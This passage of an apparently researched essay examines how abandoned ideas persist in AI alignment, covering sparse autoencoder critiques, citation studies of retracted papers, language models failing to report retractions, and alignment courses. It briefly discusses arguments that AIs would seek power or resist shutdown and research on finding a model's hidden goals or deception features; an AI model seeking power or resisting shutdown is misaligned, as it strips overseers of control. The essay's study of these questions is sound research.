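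The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a feature for something like deceiving the user is presumably rare. DeepMind's new collection uses a version of JumpReLU, one of the SAE types that did badly, although the team modified its training in ways the experiment didn't test.

The researchers also trained SAEs on real models while keeping the features' directions close to their random starting points. These constrained SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on several standard tests. Their features were about as easy to describe (0.87 against 0.90) and about as good for detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They were as good for editing a model's beliefs, such as making it place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people there speak (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests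 can't show whether an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the tests rather than concluding that SAEs fail.

The restriction was milder than it sounds, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a 37-degree turn leaves plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one type's reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another's editing score fell from a little over 0.7 to about 0.6. Training evidently helps, though less than the usual scores suggest.

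The same doubts apply to SAEs' competitors. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random connections. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. DeepMind's experiment did put linear probes through a harder test, since they had to work on unfamiliar prompts.

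### Back to single neurons

SAEs became popular because researchers thought single neurons were too confusing to study. Several groups challenged that assumption in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace how a model produces an answer using no more neurons than they would need SAE features.

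The interpretability company Goodfire also changed its approach. It once offered a desktop program for controlling Meta's Llama 3 model with SAE features, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In a February 2026 notice on that page, the company announced that it had deprecated the program but gave no reason. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on Goodfire's website, that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training an SAE.

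Cammarata helped create the view that the essay attacks. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this as evidence that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and it became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car feature, and that it was the only such example Cammarata ever saw. This is a much stronger disavowal than Nanda's, because Cammarata calls the old interpretation wrong and gives a reason that others can check.

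The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could make sense of only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models, and thinks many apparently unrelated jobs are connected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends a lot on what counts as one job.

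A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives firmer numbers for a different model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A language model given a description of a neuron could also distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) replied that the first result came from a single model. Across 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same error, but more neurons in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 21.5% of its neurons for each word or piece of a word, about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest one. There may therefore be an enormous number of neurons to understand at once, though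 this doesn't show that the neurons themselves are hard to understand.

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, who worked on neurons in Anthropic's fellowship program, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", as in the program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

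Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped find hidden behaviors. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. So neurons have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAE features, but they require no additional training.

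That makes neurons a bigger threat to SAEs than probes are. Probes are better at detecting known concepts, but SAEs' defenders can concede this and still argue that SAEs are useful for finding unexpected ones. If neurons prove equally good at that, there will be little reason to train an SAE.

### Inertia or disagreement?

No single team could end work on SAEs, because several groups had developed them. Anthropic and another group independently showed in 2023 that SAEs could find meaningful features in small language models, and Anthropic and OpenAI later applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, respectively. DeepMind's decision covered only its own team's work, and it explained its reasons in enough detail for others to disagree. As of 2026, no author has retracted the work that SAE researchers build on.

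Inertia probably explains some of the work on SAEs. Google DeepMind noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own team, toward fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. People who have spent two years learning to train SAEs also have a reason to hope the next version will fix the problems. The clearest sign of inertia would be a new type of SAE whose only advantage is a better reconstruction score. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues advised against focusing on that score, and the artificial-data experiment has since shown that a good score can mean little.

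Most of the dispute looks like honest disagreement, though. The two sides largely accept the same experimental results, and critics such as Nanda concede that SAEs are good at discovery. They disagree about how much discovery is worth and whether a cheaper method can do it. A researcher who uses DeepMind's free SAEs to look for strange behavior in a model, and then confirms the findings by another method, is following the team's advice.

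## What research on retracted and refuted work shows

Inertia and honest disagreement are hard to tell apart in a field as small as interpretability. Medicine and psychology have far more papers, and researchers there have measured what happens to a claim after a journal retracts the paper behind it or later experiments contradict it. Such claims usually lose support slowly, and most people who go on citing them don't mention the retraction or the contrary results.

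### Citations after a retraction

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) started with 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and collected 13,252 passages that cited one of them after the year of its retraction. They used a program to search each passage and the sentences around it for words like "retracted" and "withdrawn", and to check whether the citing paper's references included the retraction notice. They then read the matches themselves. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction, even though one mention anywhere in a citing paper counted for all of its passages.

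Researchers also cited the papers in much the same places as before, mostly in introductions and discussions. Some of those who mentioned the retraction had good reasons for citing the paper. In 62 passages they used it as an example of bad science, and in 35 they explained why they had left it out of a review.

People who cite a retracted paper are much more likely to mention the retraction if they have heard about it. The most notorious case is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38% of the works that cited it between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction, and 72% of those that cited it between 2011 and 2018 mentioned either retraction. Hsiao and Schneider also describe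 a study of two retracted Covid-19 papers, in which 47.5% of citations acknowledged the retraction.

It is less clear how much a retraction reduces citations. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median article had four citations before its retraction and one afterwards, not counting the first year. But in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 238 of 792 articles had more citations after retraction than before. Neither comparison isolates the effect of retraction. Most papers attract fewer citations as they get older, even if they aren't retracted. But a paper retracted within a few months has had little time to collect citations beforehand, and more than half of the retractions in PubMed come within two years of publication.

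There is little evidence that better labels help, though they presumably would. In the ophthalmology study, the median article had one later citation whether or not its title included the word "retraction". Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, looked at 238 documents citing retracted articles and found that the vast majority were positive about them, despite clear notices on the publisher's website. Some researchers probably cite a copy they downloaded years ago or take the reference from another paper. Others may find an unmarked version. In *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, only 98 of 120 papers had a clear label on at least one public version.

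Journals have editors, watermarks and shared databases to publicize retractions, yet only about one in twenty passages citing a retracted paper mentions the retraction. An author's notice on a forum post has none of these aids, so people who cite the post are unlikely to mention the notice much more often, except perhaps in a small community where everyone has heard about it.

### Claims that later evidence contradicted

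Most alignment proposals resemble papers that later work has undermined but nobody has retracted. In 1993, two large observational studies reported that people who chose to take vitamin E had about a 40% lower risk of heart attacks and similar events. In 2000, a large randomized trial called HOPE found no benefit, and a 2004 review of trials concluded that high doses slightly increased the risk of death.

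Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, read 172 articles that cited the 1993 studies and classified how favorable each was to vitamin E. The share of relevant articles that were favorable fell from 77% in 1997 to 57% in 2001, but half were still favorable in 2005.

These percentages overstate support for the old belief, because they cover only articles that still cited the 1993 studies. By 2006, the two studies' annual citations had fallen to 20% of their peak, while citations of other articles from the same journal and year were still at 55% of their 1997 level. Many researchers who had lost interest in vitamin E probably stopped citing the studies, so the remaining citations came disproportionately from believers. Counting favorable mentions of an old alignment proposal has the same problem, since people who have moved on rarely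 write a paper to say so.

Articles that cited the contrary evidence were much less likely to favor vitamin E. Among the articles from 2001 and 2005, 10 of the 44 that cited the HOPE trial were favorable, compared with 50 of the 68 that didn't. This could mean that the trial changed people's minds, or that people who favored vitamin E avoided citing the trial.

Tatsioni and colleagues looked at two other claims and found that people defended them in different ways. In the mid-1990s, large trials had contradicted the idea that beta-carotene prevents cancer. In 2006, 10 of the 16 classifiable articles still favored it, and none of the 10 cited the main trial against it. The evidence against using estrogen to prevent dementia was only two years old. Of 47 articles, 29 were favorable, but about half of these cited the contrary trial, and defenders argued about the women's ages, the dose and the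 type of hormone. Some of those arguments may have been right. The beta-carotene sample is tiny, but the comparison suggests that people argue against a refutation when it is recent and later stop citing it.

This research suggests that we can roughly tell disagreement from inertia by checking whether the people using an idea discuss the case against it. Most of the dispute about sparse autoencoders passes this test, but the encyclopedia entries on tool AI that leave out its author's later doubts do less well.

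*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers whose experiments had been repeated in three large replication projects, covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose results failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than papers whose results held up. The gap existed before the replications and didn't shrink afterwards. Only 12% of later citations to the failed results acknowledged the failure.

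Surprising results get attention and are also more likely to be wrong, so papers that fail to replicate can be popular without the failure causing their popularity. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. Something similar could happen with alignment proposals, since a bold claim about superintelligence is more fun to discuss than a modest one.

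Two other studies measured more directly how a failed replication affects citations. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles published in 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5–9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could have been due to chance, and fewer than 3% of later articles citing the originals also cited the replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate with what each paper's earlier trend predicted. Citations were 14% lower than predicted, at about 21 a year instead of 24, and the gap widened over time.

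Clark and colleagues' result is probably the better estimate, because they had more than twice as many papers and could follow them for longer. But psychologists became warier of old research in general during those years, which may explain part of the decline. Even if the failed replications caused all of it, the papers kept 86% of their citations.

### How citations create authority

A claim can also spread when people cite each other without checking where it came from. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened with a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibers produce β-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibers. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements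 about it.

Ten of the papers had important experimental data. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The other six received only 6%, although nobody had refuted them and two came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers.

Greenberg gives names to several of the ways this happens:

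- *Amplification* is citing papers that contain no data on the claim, such as reviews. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the chains of citations supporting the claim.
- *Diversion* is citing a paper for something it doesn't say. One study found no β-amyloid in three of five patients and only a little in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation.
- *Transmutation* turns a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. One paper suggested that the protein might appear early in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that it does.

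To see how much the missing citations mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which everyone who supported the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, as measured by the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages.

Counting citation chains can make a problem look bigger than it is. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are two citations but three chains (A to B, B to C, and A to C), and the number of chains grows very fast as more papers join. Greenberg counted more than 220,000 supportive chains in a network with fewer than 700 citations. The 94% figure is more informative because it depends only on which experiments people chose to cite.

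A claim that spreads this way might still be roughly true. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025), Puy, Linga and colleagues used the same method on the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents and found that 60–80% of the citation chains ended at a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. When they recalculated irrigation's share of water withdrawals from the available data, they got a range of 45% to 90%. So 70% was a reasonable guess, but people had been quoting it with far too much confidence.

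The claim that Yudkowsky disowned CEV is a small example of the same process, since Wikipedia's only source for it was an entry that cited no source.

### Why a correction often isn't enough

The citation studies show what researchers write but not what they believe. Psychologists have tested belief more directly. They use the term *continued influence effect* for when false information keeps shaping people's reasoning after they have read and understood a correction.

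In the standard experiment, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert developed in 1994 from earlier work, people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that cans of paint and gas cylinders were in a closet near where the fire began, and later that the closet had been empty. They then answer questions such as why there was so much smoke or what could have caused the explosions. Many still mention the paint and gas, including people who remember the correction when asked about it.

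One explanation is that people build a causal story as they read. The paint and gas explain the smoke and explosions, which have no explanation if the closet was empty. People seem to prefer a story with a false part to an incomplete one. Another explanation, which could also be true, is that the false information and the correction both stay in memory, and the false information sometimes comes to mind by itself.

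Johnson and Seifert found that a correction works much better when it includes a replacement explanation. When a later report said that investigators had found evidence of arson, people mentioned the paint and gas much less often. The new explanation worked because arson could also account for the smoke and explosions, whereas repeating that the closet was empty would leave them unexplained.

Later researchers found other ways to improve a correction. In 2010 Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang found that warning people beforehand how the effect works, with examples, reduced it. Adding a replacement explanation reduced it further but didn't eliminate it. Repeating the false claim while correcting it can also help, because readers then connect the two. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and concluded that corrections work better when they come from whoever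 supplied the false information. They work less well when people have heard the false information many times or the correction comes long afterwards.

By these standards, alignment authors are well placed to correct their own work but usually do it too late. Turner's notice is better than most because it points readers to a post that replaces the old picture of reward with a new one. Yudkowsky's statement that a "different person" wrote his early work offers no replacement. LessWrong's removal of the sentence about CEV being obsolete protected only readers who had not yet seen it.

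These experiments are only a rough guide to how researchers think. The participants read a made-up story that they had no reason to care about and couldn't check. An alignment researcher can work through Turner's argument and decide whether it is right. But someone who half remembers a blog post from a few years ago is in a position much more like the participants'.

### Language models and retracted papers

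People increasingly ask language models to explain a field, so it matters whether the models can identify papers that shouldn't be trusted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models should have had an unusually good chance of answering correctly, because the articles were among the most discussed on social media and journals had retracted them all before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended.

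OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retracted articles (18%), Google's Gemma 3 identified 25 (16%), and a version of DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%). The models weren't guessing, since all three recognized the same 14 articles, when chance would have produced less than one, and they almost never labeled a sound paper as retracted. But they often gave false reasons for the retractions. Gemma wrote that a paper on superconductivity had been retracted partly because of fabricated data, but according to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

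In 2025, Thelwall and other colleagues had taken a less direct approach, asking a version of ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 much-discussed articles, most of them retracted, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Together the two tests suggest that a model may contain information about a retraction but leave it out of its answers unless someone asks.

These results don't apply to every model. The 2026 test used three open models from 2025 without internet access. Thelwall notes that a model with web search can look up an article's status, but it's less clear whether it would do so without being told to. Neither test involved asking a model to recommend papers to a beginner, which is closer to how someone might come across an old alignment proposal.

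Thelwall's comparison set was supposed to contain only sound articles, but three had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models received the full text of these articles, they gave the right answer in eight of nine cases. So models usually respond correctly to a warning in the text they are given. A notice at the top of a forum post should work well if a model opens the current page, but not if it relies on a copy from before the author added the notice. Nor will it help when a model reads a conference paper that has no notice, such as the official version of Turner's.

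A model probably can't make up for a missing notice by judging the work itself. Thelwall asked the same models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the articles it gave a verdict on in every journal, and GPT OSS in more than half. A reader who asked such a model whether an old alignment paper had serious problems would usually be told that it did, whatever its author now thinks.

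### Grey goo

A famous case from technology risk is "grey goo", a scenario from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book described machines that could build things atom by atom. Drexler worried that readers would be so impressed by the benefits that they would ignore the dangers, so he included a worst case in which tiny machines copy themselves out of control and consume everything around them.

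In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that nobody needs self-copying machines to make things with atomic precision, because a small factory that can't copy itself would be simpler and more efficient. That month Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for a general audience, that this left no incentive to do the difficult engineering a runaway machine would require. He called the runaway scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious dangers, such as the technology's deliberate use in military or economic competition.

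In the same article, Drexler wrote that physical law doesn't forbid the runaway copying in his grey goo scenario. He was calling the scenario irrelevant rather than false, much as Turner did with his theorems, though Drexler's reason was that engineers had found a better design.

The press largely turned an argument that nobody would have a reason to build a machine capable of runaway copying into an argument that nobody could build one. The Institute of Physics, which published the journal, announced that a nanotechnology pioneer had slain the "grey goo myths". An Australian newspaper reported Drexler as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that nanotechnology weapons were a far more serious danger. A few months afterwards, University of Toronto Magazine told readers that he had "consigned" the scenario to myth because there were too many barriers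 to runaway copying.

Drexler mainly regretted the image. He wished he had picked a less catchy name, and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also thought he should have described the technology earlier as a desktop factory, "a bulky machine with a fan, small rubber feet" and no more able to move around than a printer. The warehouse experiments support this kind of replacement, since it gives people something else to picture when they hear the word "nanotechnology". But it came 18 years late, and a desktop factory is a less gripping image than the one it was meant to replace.

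The image of grey goo survived in fiction. In the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a giant robot breaks up into a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that eat a sports stadium. In the 2017 video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, self-copying military robots have consumed all life on Earth. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had already dealt with grey goo in an annex to their July 2004 report on nanotechnology, and saw no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. Specialists can drop a scenario fairly easily while other people still associate the whole subject with it.

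### Counting citations to alignment texts

Nobody seems to have published a study like Hsiao and Schneider's for alignment, so the evidence that people overlook authors' changes of mind comes from individual examples, which can't show how common this is. For instance, Thorstad's and Tarsney's papers on power-seeking both discuss Turner's theorem without mentioning his notice.

Turner's theorem would be a good place to start, because citation databases cover the conference paper it appeared in and his notice has an exact date. A researcher could collect the passages that cite the paper from 2024 onward, allowing some time for the news to spread, and count how many mention his doubts. Nanda's dated notice on his problem list would allow the same check. Iterated amplification would be much harder to study, because no single date divides its citations into before and after.

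Counting citations per year would be misleading because the field has grown quickly. Suppose a paper gets 50 citations in one year and 100 three years later, while the number of alignment papers increases from 1,000 to 4,000. Its citations have doubled, but the share of papers citing it has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. The researcher would need to compare it with other alignment papers of the same age, and even then a decline after the notice might have another cause. For example, large language models changed what most people in the field worked on at about the time Turner wrote his notice.

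The databases would also miss a lot, because people writing on forums often link to each other's work or mention it by name without a formal reference.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what should count as a failure. Journals usually retract a paper because error or fraud has made its findings unreliable, so almost anyone who relies on it should mention the retraction. Most of the alignment authors, by contrast, changed their minds about what was useful or likely to work. A mathematician who cites Turner's theorem for its definition of power need not mention his notice, but someone who cites it as evidence that the next generation of AI systems will resist shutdown should address his objection. If only 5% of citations mentioned the notice, that could be harmless or alarming depending on the mix of these uses, so the researcher would have to read the citing passages and sort them by purpose.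 The medical figures are a better guide to cases like Cammarata's, where the author thinks the original interpretation of the data was mistaken.

A paper can influence work that doesn't cite it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper that looked at 161 papers citing work that had cited it. In 23 of them, the authors relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Outdated framings in alignment probably spread in a similar way. A student who designs an experiment on the assumption that AIs want to maximize their reward may have picked up that assumption from a lecture, without hearing of Turner's paper or his notice.

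## Whether old framings misdirect newcomers

The worry is that newcomers to alignment choose worse research topics because the material they meet first presents abandoned ideas as current. Turner made a similar claim in his 2024 memo, warning readers that confused early ideas had probably affected what they were working on, even if they disagreed with the people who came up with those ideas.

The claim that old framings misdirect newcomers could be wrong for several reasons. Courses may not present abandoned ideas as current, or may do so without changing what newcomers choose to work on. If courses do influence that choice, the new topics may be no worse than the ones newcomers would have picked otherwise.

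Old syllabuses can show whether courses have presented these ideas as current. Finding out whether the ideas misdirect newcomers needs an experiment, and BlueDot Impact is big enough to run one. According to *Technical AI Safety*, the page for its current technical course, BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and its courses are "the main entry point into the AI safety field". It could give all its groups Christiano's 2018 paper on iterated amplification, and give half of them an added paragraph on why he came to think the scheme needed more. Experienced researchers could then rate the projects people chose, without knowing who had read the added paragraph.

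Suppose 10% of the people who read the bare paper would do a project on amplification, and the extra paragraph would cut that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, BlueDot would need about 430 finished projects from each half. BlueDot's Adam Jones reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) that 50% of participants in that round completed a project, so each half would need about 860 people, and somewhat more because members of a group influence each other. That is a lot for one round of a course but manageable over a few years, and nobody seems to have tried it.

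### What beginners have read

BlueDot's alignment course grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that an effective altruism group in Cambridge ran in 2021. Ngo, who had argued with Turner about optimal policies, designed the curriculum.

Iterated amplification lasted longest in these courses. In late 2021, Ngo's syllabus spent a week on methods that split up hard tasks, introduced them as the most prominent research directions in technical safety, and assigned the 2018 paper. A year later, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* repeated that description almost word for word. This was a defensible description of the field, since OpenAI researchers had recently split up tasks to summarize whole books. But Christiano had published his objection by then and moved on to eliciting latent knowledge. The syllabus listed his report on that problem as optional reading in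 the next week's unit on interpretability, but didn't connect it to his doubts about amplification.

In 2023, BlueDot Impact made understanding amplification, the evidence for it and its limitations one of the main goals of a unit. Christiano's report was now the seventh of eleven optional readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, where probably very few people saw it. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that optional readings in the next round rarely had more than 20 readers, though he noted that some people may have read them without ticking them off.

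The 2018 paper was still a main reading in the 2024–25 version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, alongside papers on debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and on training a strong model with a weaker model's answers. By April 2026, BlueDot's newer course no longer included the paper, and its *Unit 2* had only a short introduction to ways of supervising work that people can't easily check. A copy of that introduction, *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks*, still describes iterated amplification as "the best-known task decomposition approach" and doesn't mention Christiano's later view. So beginners kept reading the paper as a main text for more than three years after Christiano published his objection.

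Courses kept up with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much better. The 2023 unit taught superposition and probes but not SAEs, which researchers were only beginning to apply successfully to language models. In March 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) set aside seven minutes for browsing features that Anthropic had found by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The 2024–25 version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* paired an explanation of this work with an essay attacking almost every argument that interpretability would make AI safer.

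The main readings in *Unit 4* of BlueDot Impact's newer course include an introduction to probes and a study of the game in which teams look for a model's secret goal. Anthropic's large SAE study of Claude 3 Sonnet is optional, as are the interpretability lessons from ARENA, a more technical training program. This is roughly the emphasis Google DeepMind's March 2025 results would suggest, and BlueDot adopted it within about a year of those results.

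Turner's theorem has had a smaller role. In late 2022 Ngo assigned Bostrom's chapter on why AIs with different goals might all seek power, and listed a video about the theorem as optional. He described the theorem as proving that "many agents converge to power-seeking", without Turner's caveats. Turner's notice came months later. But in his notes for that week, Ngo explained that a trained system doesn't consult its reward function while it works, so its goals may not match the reward. Everyone taking the course could therefore read a large part of Turner's later objection.

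The idea behind the theorem is still taught. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team* covers arguments that AIs would adopt such intermediate goals. That doesn't conflict with Turner's notice, which is about his theorems, not the older informal argument. A bigger problem is that some courses overstate the argument. In 2023, BlueDot Impact summarized the strategies that different AIs would share as "aiming to gain power over the world". A beginner who read that summary wouldn't notice the gap Thorstad complains about between power being useful to AIs and AIs taking it from humanity.

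None of the course outlines has a unit on CEV, Friendly AI or tool AI. The closest is agent foundations, the mathematical research that MIRI took up after its early attempts at designing a Friendly AI. It shared a week with other subjects in 2021 and 2022 and had its own unit in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*. By March 2024 the course no longer covered it. BlueDot later gave participants a page on what it had left out. A copy of that page, *Developmental Interpretability*, says agent foundations is still worth caring about because future AI systems may not be neural networks like today's. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* wanted a separate course on agent foundations.

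### Textbooks and copies

Course designers also borrow from earlier syllabuses. The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), grew out of a university seminar in Paris. One of the people behind the book wrote in a Manifund funding request that the seminar's first syllabus was "loosely inspired" by AI Safety Fundamentals. Iterated amplification carried over into the *Atlas*, which presents amplification and distillation, in its chapter on supervising advanced AI, as a way to produce progressively better training signals for tasks that are hard to evaluate. *AGISF Week 4*, a LessWrong post from another Paris course that used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, introduces amplification as an important proposal.

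Some copies of courses have stayed in use longer than the originals. In fall 2025, TAISI, a student group in Toronto, ran a reading program that was almost identical to BlueDot's older alignment course. The group said so and linked to the source, but the copy doesn't update when BlueDot changes its own list.

Other authors avoid the issue by organizing their material differently. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* begins with kinds of catastrophe, such as malicious use and an AI race, then covers broad tasks like monitoring and robustness. A 2025 Harvard course, described in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), focused on measurement and scale. A book about monitoring doesn't need to introduce a scheme as somebody's plan, so it is less likely to mislead readers about who still believes in it. Russell and Norvig made a similar change when they replaced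 friendliness with value alignment.

Courses presented one of the six ideas, iterated amplification, as a leading approach for years after its author had lowered his support for it. The lessons did invite criticism of the idea. In 2022, Ngo asked participants why a perfect version of HCH, the endless tree of people consulting people, might still not be aligned. There is much less to criticize in how courses presented the other five ideas.

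### Turner's years as a student

Turner gives the best firsthand account of how a newcomer picks the wrong topic. In 2022, as he finished his doctorate, he published a long list of the mistakes he thought he had made.

Turner had wanted to be like Yudkowsky, Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, and felt he owed it to the field to learn what they knew. So he studied analysis and topology, which also gave him an obvious next step. He worried about upvotes and about someone finding a hole in his work. When something by a high-status person confused him, he assumed he was misreading it. In 2019 a colleague, Daniel Filan, suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner didn't feel ready and went back to proving theorems, which he found more comfortable. He came to regret the time he had spent on power-seeking and, before that, on how to limit an AI's side effects.

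One reader who agreed with Turner thought that newcomers naturally imitate the field's established researchers and try to justify their work in those researchers' terms. Another was less sure that Turner had been wrong to defer, because in this reader's experience a new doctoral student who finds a paper confusing has usually misunderstood it.

By 2024 Turner put more of the blame for his lost hours on what he had read, especially a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and concluded that it looked unpromising as a route to safe AI. AI companies later used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's ratings, to make chatbots far more helpful and better behaved.

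If Turner is right, a passage in Bostrom's famous book sent him in the wrong direction. But Bostrom hadn't abandoned the passage, so a syllabus that flagged abandoned ideas wouldn't have warned Turner about it. His experience supports the claim that mistaken ideas misdirect newcomers, which is broader and more plausible than the claim that abandoned ideas do. It also suggests that warnings don't always work, since Turner carried on after Ngo told him directly that he was studying the wrong thing.

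In spring 2022 Turner became excited about a new approach from another researcher, Quintin Pope. He gave it only about a 5% chance of being a fairly short route to solving alignment, but that was enough to make him lose hope in several older approaches, including iterated amplification, although he had found no new objection to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to them because he had nothing better to hope for. Similarly, people in the warehouse-fire experiments stopped blaming the paint and gas much more easily once they had another explanation.

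This is all one person's memory of his own motives, and he was explaining work he had come to regret. He was also more independent than the list suggests. In 2018 he decided he would rather be expelled than miss an AI safety internship, and he found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety.

### What participants go on to work on

BlueDot publishes plenty of data on its courses, but apparently not how many participants work on each subject. According to Jones, between March and June 2024 the share of participants who completed a project rose from 36% to 50%, and the share of submitted projects that BlueDot rated as high-quality rose from 42% to 56%. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* estimated that around 1,000 of the organization's roughly 5,000 graduates at the time had jobs it considered high-impact. A high-quality project on an unpromising topic would count as a success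 in the project figures, and knowing that someone works at an AI company reveals little about what they do there.

BlueDot has put good projects from its March 2024 course online, so anyone could start sorting them by topic. If projects on splitting up tasks became rarer after the amplification paper left the reading list, that would be weak evidence that the list affects which projects people choose. It would be weak because BlueDot redesigned its courses at the same time, and AI had changed so much that people would have picked different projects anyway.

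At least one person has reported that a course changed their direction. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who took the newer version wrote that the interpretability unit "changed what I'm working on". Participants in 2024 also told BlueDot that they most enjoyed the sessions on interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check) because of their technical depth. Someone has very likely picked a topic because they enjoyed reading about it. But the engineer took the version of the course with the fewest outdated readings, so their account doesn't show that an old idea influenced their choice.

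Mentors read many project proposals every year and would notice if the same few ideas kept turning up, but nobody seems to have collected their accounts. The claim that reading lists change what newcomers work on therefore rests only on anecdote. There isn't even anecdotal evidence that an abandoned proposal led a particular student to a worse topic than they would otherwise have chosen.

### Other things that steer newcomers

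Job prospects probably influence what newcomers study more than reading lists do. BlueDot tells applicants that its technical course prepares them for safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for competitive fellowships. Someone who wants one of those places has good reason to study what the hiring teams work on now. Proposals those teams have dropped will seem a poor use of time, even if an old syllabus features them prominently.

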